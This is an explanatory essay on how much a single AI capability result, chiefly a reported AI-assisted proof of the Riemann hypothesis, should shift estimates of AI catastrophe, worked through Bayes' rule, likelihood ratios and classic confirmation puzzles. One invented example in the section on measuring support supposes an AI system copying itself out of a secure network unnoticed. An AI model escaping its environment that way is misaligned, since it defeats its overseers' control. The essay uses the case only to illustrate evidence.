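# How much a single AI capability result should change estimates of risk from advanced AI

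## The question and the probability needed to answer it

Companies and researchers regularly report that an AI system has done something new, such as proving a theorem or finishing a day's programming without help. Such a report is a capability result, meaning a finding that an AI system can or cannot do a particular task at a particular level. Many people who follow the field have a risk estimate, which is their probability that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe of a stated kind by a stated date. How much a capability result should change a risk estimate is a question for confirmation theory, the part of philosophy that studies when and how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

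In November 2026 two well-known commentators gave nearly opposite readings of the same result. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and these zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026). Few people had expected it so soon. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, had put only a 10% chance on AI or anyone else solving another of the Millennium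 problems (a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis) by the end of the year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could end humanity, called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" in a post quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That isn't weapons-grade, but the same process may be able to enrich it further. He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI.

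Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, found the proof amazing but thought people were misreading it. A gifted mathematician guided the work for months. The work also relied on the proof assistant Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus likened the result to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not generalize to much else. He was writing about general intelligence and the stock market, not catastrophe, but his argument applies to risk estimates too. If the ability is confined to mathematics, the result should change them little.

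Neither of them gives a number, so it is hard to tell how far apart they really are. A more exact question would be: **by what factor should this report change a stated risk estimate?**

A risk estimate is unclear unless it states the outcome. People often quote their "p(doom)", a personal probability that AI ends very badly for humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization, and that there is no standard method for arriving at the figure. Estimates also vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

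### Three estimates that people run together

Someone who reacts to the Riemann proof with "this is much worse than I thought" could be revising their estimate of when transformative AI (AI able to do nearly all economically valuable thinking work) will arrive, how likely a catastrophe is if it does arrive, or the overall risk by some date. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, has included questions close to each of these.

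The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, using the panel's own definition. The system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

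On danger, the panel fixed the kind of AI progress and then asked for the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) sets the bar for a catastrophe at the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The overall figures, which assume neither scenario, appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Median expert answers from May and June 2026 were:

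| AI catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | Overall | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The table puts a rough ceiling on how much a capability result can raise a risk estimate by changing beliefs about the speed of progress alone. If an expert held exactly these medians and a result fully convinced them that progress will be rapid, their estimate of the risk by 2100 would double, from 5% to 10%. Their estimate for 2030 would slightly more than triple. These ceilings are approximate because the medians come from many people and may not be consistent as one person's beliefs. For a larger increase, the result would also have to change what the expert expects to happen if progress is rapid.

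It could also lower that probability. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that the proof points to short timelines but denies that anyone's p(doom) should rise. Snider argues that Claude worked on the problem for long stretches without supervision and did nothing alarming, and that superhuman research ability came before broad autonomy in the real world. On this view, AI might do much of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) before it becomes too dangerous to use. A commenter replied that this depends on how hard alignment is. The news is excellent if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, but if it's far harder, AI developers have mainly gained a tool for building stronger AI. So two people can agree that advanced AI will arrive sooner than expected and still disagree about whether the overall risk went up or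 down.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone's credence before taking a piece of evidence into account is their prior, their credence afterwards is their posterior, and the change from prior to posterior is the update.

The strength of the evidence enters through the likelihood ratio: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. (Other measures of support exist, but this one fits the arithmetic best.) The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite. A credence of 10% is odds of 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. With $H$ for the hypothesis and $E$ for the evidence, Bayes' rule is then

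$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

or in words, posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The more familiar version of the rule is $P(H \mid E) = P(H)\,P(E \mid H)/P(E)$. Writing the same thing for "not $H$" and dividing one equation by the other gives the odds form, because $P(E)$ cancels. The cancellation is convenient, since nobody has to work out how probable the evidence was overall.

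Suppose a capability result has a likelihood ratio of 2, so that it was twice as probable in a world headed for an AI catastrophe as in a world that avoids one. Someone at 10% starts with odds of 1 to 9. Doubling gives 2 to 9, and turning that back into a probability gives 2/11, or about 18%. The same evidence does this to other people:

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior | Change in percentage points |
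|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% | +1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | +8 |
| 40% | 2 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 57.1% | +17 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 38 to 1 | 97.4% | +2 |

All four people agree on how strong the evidence is, but their estimates move by very different numbers of percentage points. This is because updating multiplies the odds, and doubling the odds changes a probability most near the middle of the scale. (For a likelihood ratio $L$, the largest change comes at a prior of $1/(1+\sqrt{L})$, which is about 41% for $L = 2$.) So a shift of one point doesn't show that someone is ignoring the news, and a person at 95% can be very alarmed by a result while hardly updating on it. A prior of exactly 0% never moves, though most of the researchers who answered 0% were presumably rounding.

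"By what factor" therefore means a factor that multiplies the odds. For small risks, odds and probabilities are nearly equal, so the distinction hardly matters. Doubling the odds nearly doubles a prior probability of 1%, but it raises a prior of 40% only about 1.4 times, to 57%.

One published figure already has this form. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a dashboard on which four AI models forecast catastrophic risks, and in September 2026 they put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.47%. Each model also forecast the best AI system's score six months later on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. When each assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, their combined risk estimate rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.67%. Because the risk is so small, the likelihood ratio is also approximately 1.42. That ratio is for moderately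 higher capability than expected across the whole frontier of AI, so it is a useful comparison for anyone considering a tenfold increase because of one theorem.

### Where a likelihood ratio comes from

People also differ over the ratio itself. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, imagines an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. Beforehand, a skeptic who puts existential risk at one in a million gives such an attack a 1% chance, and a worried person who puts the risk at 10% gives it an 80% chance. After the attack, the skeptic's estimate rises to one in a thousand and the worried person's to 10.2%. The attack should move the skeptic more, since the skeptic thought it much less likely, but writing the numbers down makes it possible to find two errors. Hickman calls the skeptic's update tenfold when it is a thousandfold. The update is also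 inconsistent with the skeptic's prior, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand risk after it imply a prior of at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated one in a million. Either the prior was too low or the planned update is too large.

Estimating the ratio is harder than multiplying by it. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a person has to be able to imagine each hypothesis being true, in enough detail to work out what else would follow. That's easy for a biased coin. For the Riemann proof, it means imagining a world in which AI causes a catastrophe this century, asking how probable it is that a mathematician and an AI system prove the hypothesis by late 2026, and then doing the same for a world in which AI causes no catastrophe. The ratio is 2 if the answers are 30% and 15%, and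 it is also 2 if they are 2% and 1%, although the proof would be much more surprising in the second case.

Yudkowsky's uranium comparison implies that the ratio is well above 1, because catastrophe would depend on the kind of ability the proof required. Marcus's Deep Blue comparison suggests that it is close to 1, because such a specialized success is about as likely in either world. The two could argue about the ratio without first agreeing on a prior. The LessWrong essay recommends roughly this approach, which is to discuss the individual steps of an update instead of exchanging final probabilities.

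### Putting numbers on something that has never happened

A catastrophe caused by AI would be a one-off event with no past frequency to count, but a person can still have a credence about it, which is how strongly they believe it will happen. The main practical reason to express credences as numbers is clarity. Hickman cites a study in which 23 NATO officers gave widely scattered answers when asked what common phrases of likelihood meant to them, so "a negligible risk" may convey very little. Numbers also make changes over time visible. Before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, newspapers published confident articles on both sides, while the crowd forecast on the site Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January, then to 70% about two weeks before the attack.

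The best-known objection comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments have no good reason to trust these numbers, though they accept that probabilities for unique events can make sense in principle and don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction by AI has no comparable set of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid catastrophe either, but physics links the frequency of small impacts to that of large ones, and no such theory exists for AI. Without past cases or a theory, they write, the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers", and the estimates vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 was 3% among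 AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The blogger titotal adds, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, that a trend fitted to deaths from today's AI would describe today's AI, while the worry is about systems that don't exist yet.

A forecaster's good track record doesn't show that these estimates are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, reliably showing that this forecaster is worse would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts. So someone could have an excellent record on elections and wars and still overstate tiny risks a thousandfold.

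This is a strong objection to treating any particular prior as authoritative, but a weaker one to asking by what factor a result should change the odds. If the median expert and the median superforecaster from that tournament agreed that some result had a likelihood ratio of 2, they would move to 5.8% and 0.76%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of nearly eight, even though they agreed on the strength of the evidence. But the ratio is a judgment too, and the two critics also claim that there is "little evidence that can change one's beliefs one way or another" about AI existential risk. This could mean that every capability result so far has a likelihood ratio near 1. That is also an estimate of how probable these results were in safe and unsafe worlds, and it needs the same kind of justification as an estimate of 2 or 5. It could also mean that nobody can tell what the ratios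 are. In that case, "the Riemann proof changes nothing" is as unsupported as "the Riemann proof changes everything", and the most anyone can offer is a range of ratios with reasons for its two ends.

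## Evidence that falls short of proof

The Riemann proof can justify a higher estimate of catastrophic risk without proving anything about that risk. After an alarming AI result, somebody usually replies that it proves nothing about catastrophe. That is nearly always true, but it doesn't settle whether the result is evidence.

Credences come in degrees, a central idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, so evidence can raise a credence a little without bringing it close to certainty. The word "proof" suggests instead that a belief is either established or not.

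### Making firm and making firmer

Rudolf Carnap, one of the founders of modern confirmation theory, noticed that "to confirm" can mean either "making firm" or "making firmer" (Carnap 1962, quoted in Mayo 2013, *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox*). Evidence makes a hypothesis firm if the hypothesis is highly probable given the evidence. It makes a hypothesis firmer if it raises the probability at all, even if the probability remains low.

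Mayo uses an example from the philosopher Karl Popper to show that evidence can raise the probability of a claim and still leave it more likely false than true. Someone rolls a fair die and announces that the number is even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, while the probability of anything else falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The announcement is evidence for a six, yet "not a six" is still twice as probable.

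*Confirmation Theory* (Maher, 2005) gives a more extreme case. The hypothesis is that a fair coin will land heads on all of 1,000 tosses, and the first toss lands heads. This doubles the probability of the hypothesis, a likelihood ratio of about 2. But the probability is still below 1 in $10^{300}$, and nobody would say that one toss had confirmed the hypothesis.

Risk estimates can behave the same way. An expert whose estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 doubles from 5% to 10% still thinks the catastrophe is nine times as likely not to happen as to happen. "This proves nothing" and "this is evidence" are then both true, and a skeptic using the first sense of "confirm" can argue for a long time with a worried person using the second. Philosophers have also confused the two senses. Maher points out that Carl Hempel, whose papers from the 1940s shaped the field, proposed four principles of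 confirmation, two of which fit only the first sense and two only the second.

The second sense is the useful one for judging a single result. **Evidence supports a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability, even slightly.** In symbols, $E$ supports $H$ when $P(H \mid E) > P(H)$, which is equivalent to a likelihood ratio above 1.

Under this definition, if $E$ supports $H$, then the absence of $E$ has to count against $H$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a forensic psychiatrist who treats a child's report of abuse as evidence of a parent's guilt, and would treat the child's denial the same way. Both can be evidence in the "making firm" sense, since guilt might be probable either way, but they can't both be evidence in the "making firmer" sense. So a person who counts an AI system's success on a dangerous task as evidence of risk can't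 also count its failure as evidence of the same risk, on the ground that the system may be hiding its ability.

### How to measure support

Evidence can support a claim to different degrees, and the obvious ways of measuring that support disagree. Suppose a reader learns of two results (all numbers here are invented). Result A is that an AI system finished a month of programming alone. The reader previously had a 50% credence that AI progress to 2030 will be rapid, and thinks A is three times as probable if progress will be rapid as if it won't. Result B is that an AI system copied itself out of a secure network without anyone noticing. The reader previously had a 1% credence in an AI catastrophe by 2100, and thinks B is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

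| | Result A (for rapid progress) | Result B (for catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 1% |
| Posterior | 75% | 9.2% |
| Difference | +25 points | +8.2 points |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 10 |
| Weight of evidence | 0.48 | 1.00 |

A gives about three times as much support as B by the difference measure (the posterior minus the prior), but much less support than B by the likelihood ratio.

The last row of the table gives the weight of evidence, a measure from Good (1967), *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*. This is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (base 10 in the table). It is zero for a result that has no bearing on the hypothesis, positive for one that supports it and negative for one that counts against it. A logarithm rises with its input, so the weight of evidence and the likelihood ratio always rank results in the same order. The logarithm is useful because weights from independent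 results add up.

Fitelson (1999), in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, pointed out that many arguments about the strength of evidence depend on an unstated choice of measure. One such argument is "A matters more than B, because it moved my estimate further", which works with the difference measure but fails with the likelihood ratio.

For a single hypothesis and prior, all of these measures rank results in the same order, because each rises with the posterior. Their rankings can differ when someone compares effects on different hypotheses, or on people with different priors. Conversations about AI often include both comparisons, such as "this changed my timelines but hardly touched my p(doom)" or "it moved me by ten points and you by only one".

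The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety needs the change in probability, because the expected harm depends on it. Someone judging the quality of the evidence does better with the likelihood ratio. Suppose two results each have a likelihood ratio of 3 for rapid progress, and are independent once one knows whether progress will be rapid. Starting from 50%, the first raises the probability by 25 percentage points and the second by only 15, though they are equally good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that, given two basic conditions, only the likelihood ratio and measures that rank evidence in the same way give such a result the same strength whether it comes first or second.

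### Ravens and white shoes

A definition this permissive counts some strange things as evidence. The most famous example is Hempel's, which rests on two assumptions that he restates in *The White Shoe* (1967). The first is that whatever supports a hypothesis also supports any logically equivalent hypothesis. The second is that any F that is G supports "all F are G". "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A white shoe isn't black and isn't a raven, so it supports the claim that all ravens are black.

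The usual Bayesian answer is that seeing a non-black object that isn't a raven may well support the claim that all ravens are black, but by a negligible amount. Suppose the only rival hypothesis is that one raven in a hundred isn't black, and that the world contains ten million ravens and $10^{15}$ non-black objects. If someone picks a raven at random, it is certain to be black if all ravens are black and 99% likely to be black otherwise, so finding a black one gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.01. If someone instead picks a non-black object at random, it is certain not to be a raven if all ravens are black, and has a one in ten billion chance of being a raven otherwise. Finding that it isn't a raven therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.0000000001. It would take roughly a hundred million such observations to provide as much evidence as one black raven.

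The support can even be zero. The encyclopedia's entry considers someone who picks from all objects, not only the non-black ones. If the color of ravens affects neither the number of ravens nor the number of black things that aren't ravens, then finding a non-black non-raven is equally probable under both hypotheses. So the same shoe can be very weak evidence or none, depending on how someone picked it.

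Much of the everyday evidence that AI is safe is weak. Each harmless conversation with a chatbot fits the hypothesis that AI will never cause a catastrophe, and probably supports it slightly. But nearly all such conversations would also be harmless even if a far more capable system were going to cause a catastrophe in 2040. Saying that a result "fits" a hypothesis, or is "an example of" it, therefore tells readers almost nothing about how strongly the result supports it.

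### When an example counts against the rule

Good went further and argued that a case that fits a hypothesis can be evidence against it. Suppose we know we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 crows, all of them black, and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Someone picks a bird at random, and it's a black crow.

The chance of seeing a black crow was about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and about 1 in 1,000 in the second, where not all crows are black. Seeing one therefore favors the second world by a factor of about 10. Someone who had thought the two worlds equally likely should now think there is only about a 9% chance that all crows are black.

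Good's formula splits the evidence into two parts. The first is that the bird is a crow. Crows are ten times as common in the second world, so this counts against "all crows are black" by a factor of about 10. The second part is that the crow is black, which counts in favor by a factor of 1.001, since one crow in 1,001 is white in the second world. It's easy to consider only the color and overlook the much stronger evidence that the bird is a crow.

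Hempel objected that the original assumption concerned the statement "this is a crow and it is black" considered alone, whereas Good had added detailed information about both worlds. Hempel thought it undeniable that the statement alone supports the hypothesis. He may be right, but people don't estimate risk from isolated statements. Carnap held that a person's credence should rest on all their relevant evidence, a requirement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* discusses. Everyone who reads about an AI result already knows a good deal about AI, so Good's version of the problem applies to them.

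Something similar could easily happen with AI. Even a company's report that its new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus could lower a reader's estimate of risk. Suppose the reader isn't sure whether companies test their models thoroughly and publish what they find, or hardly test them at all, and expects models to be equally capable in both cases. If they think such a report has a 60% chance of appearing when testing is thorough and a 15% chance when it isn't, the report favors thorough testing by a factor of 4. If they also think thorough testing makes a catastrophe much less likely, their risk estimate should go down. A reader who was already sure that companies test thoroughly, and had expected them to find nothing, should raise theirs.

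### Claims that ride along with other claims

Another puzzle, the tacking problem, is that a result that supports one claim also seems to support that claim joined to an unrelated one. In Mayo's example, measurements of starlight bending around the sun support Einstein's general theory of relativity. They would then also support the combined claim that the theory is correct and that the radioactivity of water released from the Fukushima nuclear plant is within acceptable levels.

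Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, accept that the combined claim gains support. They call a claim $X$ irrelevant if adding it to $H$ doesn't change how probable the evidence is, so that $P(E \mid H \text{ and } X) = P(E \mid H)$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(H \text{ and } X \mid E) = P(H \text{ and } X) \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

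The last fraction is above 1 whenever $E$ supports $H$, so $E$ makes the combined claim more probable too. But Hawthorne and Fitelson also prove that the combined claim gains less support than $H$ alone, by either the difference measure or the likelihood ratio, unless $X$ was already certain given $H$.

For AI, the tacked-on claim might be that people will be unable to control advanced AI. Suppose the reader thinks this claim has a 10% chance of being true, however fast progress is, and that result A, the month of programming, was equally probable whether or not the claim is true.

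| Claim | Before result A | After result A | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress will be rapid | 50% | 75% | 3 |
| Progress will be rapid and people will be unable to control AI | 5% | 7.5% | 1.5 |
| Progress will be rapid and people will be able to control AI | 45% | 67.5% | 2.5 |
| People will be unable to control AI | 10% | 10% | 1 |

The frightening story in the second row did become more probable, and the reader is right to say so. But all of the increase comes from the part about speed. The result gives no support to the claim that people will be unable to control AI, which stays at 10%. (If rapid progress makes control harder, the two claims aren't independent and the last row would rise as well.)

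The tacking problem looks worse if we assume that evidence for a whole story must be evidence for each part of it. The starlight measurements would then support the claim about Fukushima, and any evidence for anything would support everything. Hawthorne and Fitelson's solution therefore requires giving up this assumption, which also fails in more ordinary cases. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry, we learn that one company increased its revenue. This supports the hypothesis that every company in its industry did, but it may lower the probability that a particular competitor did, since the first company may have taken the competitor's customers.

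Mayo isn't satisfied with the solution. Even if the combined claim gains less support, she argues, it has not had a real test, because nothing in the starlight measurements could have revealed that the Fukushima claim was false. In her view, data that merely fit a claim are not yet good evidence for it. Her complaint is partly about how to use the word "evidence", and the probabilities in the table are the same whichever word one prefers. But it is useful to ask, as she does, whether a capability result would have been any less likely if a given part of the story were false. For the month of programming and the claim about control, the reader's answer was no.

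The second and third rows of the table contradict each other, but result A supports both. Maher gives a simple example. Before two tosses of a fair coin, "heads then tails" and "heads then heads" each have a probability of 1/4. If the first toss lands heads, both rise to 1/2. In the AI case, the result makes both kinds of rapid progress more probable and slow progress less probable. A person who fears rapid progress and a person who welcomes it can each correctly say that the result supports their view, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Snider did with the Riemann proof.

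### Evidence against which rival?

Result A is good evidence against slow progress but no evidence about control, so the odds between those two kinds of rapid progress stay at 1 to 9. How strongly it supports rapid progress without control therefore depends on the alternative being considered. Any capability result has evidential value only relative to stated rival hypotheses and background knowledge.

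The Riemann proof can help compare three hypotheses about AI progress. The first is that progress is fast across nearly all intellectual work. The second is that it has almost stopped. The third, which is close to Marcus's view, is that it is fast in fields like mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and slow elsewhere. Suppose the proof had a 30% chance of arriving by late 2026 if progress is fast, whether broadly or only in checkable fields, and a 3% chance if progress has almost stopped. The proof then favors broad progress over stalled progress by a factor of 10, but it doesn't favor broad progress over progress only in checkable fields.

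This complicates the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, which compares a hypothesis with its denial. "Progress is not fast across the board" covers both rivals, and the probability of the proof given that denial depends on how much credence each rival gets. Here are two readers who agree on all three of the chances above, and who both start with a 40% credence in broad progress:

| | First reader | Second reader |
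|---|---|---|
| Prior for broad progress | 40% | 40% |
| Prior for stalled progress | 50% | 10% |
| Prior for narrow progress | 10% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio for broad progress against its denial | 4 | 1.2 |
| Posterior for broad progress | 73% | 44% |

The first reader makes a large update and the second a very small one, though both started from the same estimate and neither made a mistake. They would do better to discuss why one of them took the stalled hypothesis so seriously, and the other the narrow one. Arguing over whether the proof is "strong evidence of fast progress" would not resolve their disagreement.

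Mayo raises a harder problem. In science, the denial of a theory includes every alternative that nobody has thought of yet, and it's unclear how anyone could estimate the probability of the evidence under those alternatives. "AI will not cause a catastrophe" has the same problem because it covers a huge range of possible futures. Comparing two specific hypotheses avoids this, but the result applies only to those two. A likelihood ratio for catastrophe against no catastrophe has to include a guess about the alternatives nobody has specified.

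Current results cannot distinguish between some rival hypotheses. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented predicates to make this point, and the encyclopedia's version is "blite", which applies to things that are black if examined before some future date and white if first examined after it. Every raven seen so far fits "all ravens are blite" as well as it fits "all ravens are black". In the same way, every capability result up to the end of 2026 fits both "AI progress stays fast until 2035" and "AI progress stays fast until the end of 2026 and then stops". If the two hypotheses agree about everything up to that date, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for each of those results, however impressive it is. Anyone who finds the second hypothesis far-fetched is relying on their prior or on other evidence about what drives progress, such as plans for new data centers.

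## Why only the unexpected part of a result counts

The less a reader expected a result, the more it can change their estimate of risk. A reader who was certain that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 would have no reason to change their estimate when it did, but one who gave it a 10% chance could change theirs a lot.

Suppose a result $E$ may or may not arrive, and a reader has some credence in a hypothesis $H$. The hypothesis can be true together with the result or without it, so $P(H) = P(H \text{ and } E) + P(H \text{ and not } E)$. Each part equals the chance of that outcome times the chance of $H$ given that outcome, which gives

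$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

A reader's credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold after seeing the result, weighted by how probable each outcome is. Yudkowsky named this rule in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If someone will probably see weak evidence for a claim, there must be a small chance that they will see strong evidence against it.

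Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, applies the rule to a future AI model. In his example, a reader is 80% confident that the model will be "scary smart", whatever that means to them. They put the chance of doom (an existential catastrophe from AI that doesn't share human aims) at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their estimate today has to be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. If the model is scary smart, their estimate rises by 8 percentage points, and if it disappoints, their estimate falls by 32. The drop is four times as large because a disappointing model is a quarter as likely as a scary smart one. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.4 in favor of doom for a scary smart model, but about 6.5 against doom for a disappointing one.

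Subtracting $P(H)$ from $P(H \mid E)$ gives the size of the update directly:

$$P(H \mid E) - P(H) = P(\text{not } E) \times \big[P(H \mid E) - P(H \mid \text{not } E)\big]$$

The bracket is the difference the result makes, and the factor in front of it is how strongly the reader expected the result not to happen. Here are five readers who agree with Carlsmith's 50% and 10% but had different expectations of the model:

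| Credence that the model will be scary smart | Doom estimate before | Doom estimate after it is | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 50% | +2 |
| 80% | 42% | 50% | +8 |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| 20% | 18% | 50% | +32 |
| 5% | 12% | 50% | +38 |

All five end up equally worried. The first has hardly moved, because that reader was already worried about a model like this one.

### Saying 18% now and 50% later

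Carlsmith mainly worries about a reader who fails to do this in advance. The model is a long way off and hard to picture, so the reader guesses that doom would be 20% likely if the model were scary smart and 10% likely otherwise. They think there is an 80% chance that it will be scary smart, so their overall estimate of doom today is 18%. Then the model arrives, the reader tries it, and their estimate jumps to 50%.

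The table shows that an estimate of 18% would have been fine for someone who gave the model only a 20% chance of being that good. This reader gave it an 80% chance, so if they could have foreseen their own reaction, they should have estimated 42% before seeing the result.

Carlsmith uses a bet to show the inconsistency. Before the model exists, the reader agrees that if it turns out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs. (Nobody could collect on the ticket, but the bet tests whether the reader's probabilities are consistent.) At a 20% probability of doom, the ticket is worth $20, so the sale looks profitable. Once the model turns out scary smart, the reader's probability is 50%, and they must sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

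You can't tell from the arithmetic which number is wrong. Carlsmith tends to trust his later self, who has seen more, and he raised his published estimate of 5% partly because he expected to become more frightened than 5% implied. But he accepts that reactions up close can be less reliable than reactions from a distance. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now because of that.

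A jump from 20% to 50% isn't always a mistake, either. "Scary smart" covers many possible models, and a conditional forecast (a probability that assumes some other event has happened) is an average over all of them. The reader could consistently expect to be at 50% after a quarter of those models and at 10% after the rest, which averages to 20%. To justify the jump, they need to be able to say what was unusual about the model that actually arrived, and the fact that it matched people's predictions would be a poor reason.

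People can easily make the mistake of changing their estimates in response to a vivid result that they already expected. In April 2023, researchers described 25 AI agents living in a simulated town, and Carlsmith noticed himself becoming more inclined to think that he lives in a simulation too. Yet a year earlier, he would have put a very high probability on somebody building such a thing.

### The limit on how much a credence can grow

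Conservation of expected evidence also limits how worried a person can expect to become. Suppose someone has a credence $p$ and thinks there is a chance $q$ that it will one day be $x$ times as high. Their future credences must average to $p$, and none of them can be below zero. The high outcome alone contributes $q \times xp$ to the average, so

$$q \times xp \le p, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad q \le \frac{1}{x}$$

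**The chance that a credence ever grows $x$-fold is at most $1/x$.** This holds for a lifetime of updates as well as a single one, because if a person stopped updating the first time their credence reached the target, their average final credence would still have to equal their starting credence, $p$.

The limits are strict for a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, and equally strict for someone who is 99.9% sure of doom, since that person gives survival a 0.1% chance.

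| The skeptic's risk estimate rises from 0.1% to at least | The pessimist's falls from 99.9% to at most | Largest chance they can give this |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.2% |

These maximums require the credence to drop to zero in every other case, which few people expect. If the skeptic thinks their estimate will never fall below 0.05%, the chance that it ever reaches 1% is at most about 5%, because $(0.1 - 0.05)/(1 - 0.05) \approx 0.053$.

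Many skeptics break these limits without noticing. Carlsmith imagines someone whose risk estimate will stay below one in a thousand until the argument for AI risk passes conventional academic review. If they think there's a 10% chance of a paper making that argument in *Nature* within ten years, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above one in a thousand. A pessimist at 99.9% who can easily imagine a few years of good safety research bringing them down to 90% is also too confident now.

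For a single result the limit takes an even simpler form. A result that had a probability $P(E)$ can multiply a credence by at most $1/P(E)$. The superforecasters who gave a 10% chance to anyone solving another Millennium problem in 2026 could therefore multiply a risk estimate by at most ten on learning that somebody had. Even that would require them to think a catastrophe impossible if nobody had. (Learning which problem it was, and that an AI system did much of the work, is further information with a limit of its own.)

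These limits assume that people's stated probabilities reflect real judgments. Carlsmith describes someone who, when pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in $10^{50}$ and a second later says one in $10^{40}$. Under the rule, that revision had at most a one in ten billion chance of happening. But the person had made up the first number. A skeptic who realizes that their old estimate was careless should likewise correct it at once, by as much as needed, rather than keep the new estimate low to make the old one look reasonable.

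### Why the direction can still be predictable

The rule concerns the average future credence, so a person can know which way their credence will probably move. The reader at 42% thinks there's an 80% chance that they will soon be at 50%. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election expects the morning paper to raise that to 100%. They can't move to 100% today because there's a 1% chance that the paper will lower their credence to zero.

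Evidence also tends to lead people toward the truth. In an example from *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a hypothesis starts at 50%, and its expected probability after seeing the data is 60% if it is true and 40% if it is false. So someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over the years. If they keep becoming more worried, their estimate may be wrong.

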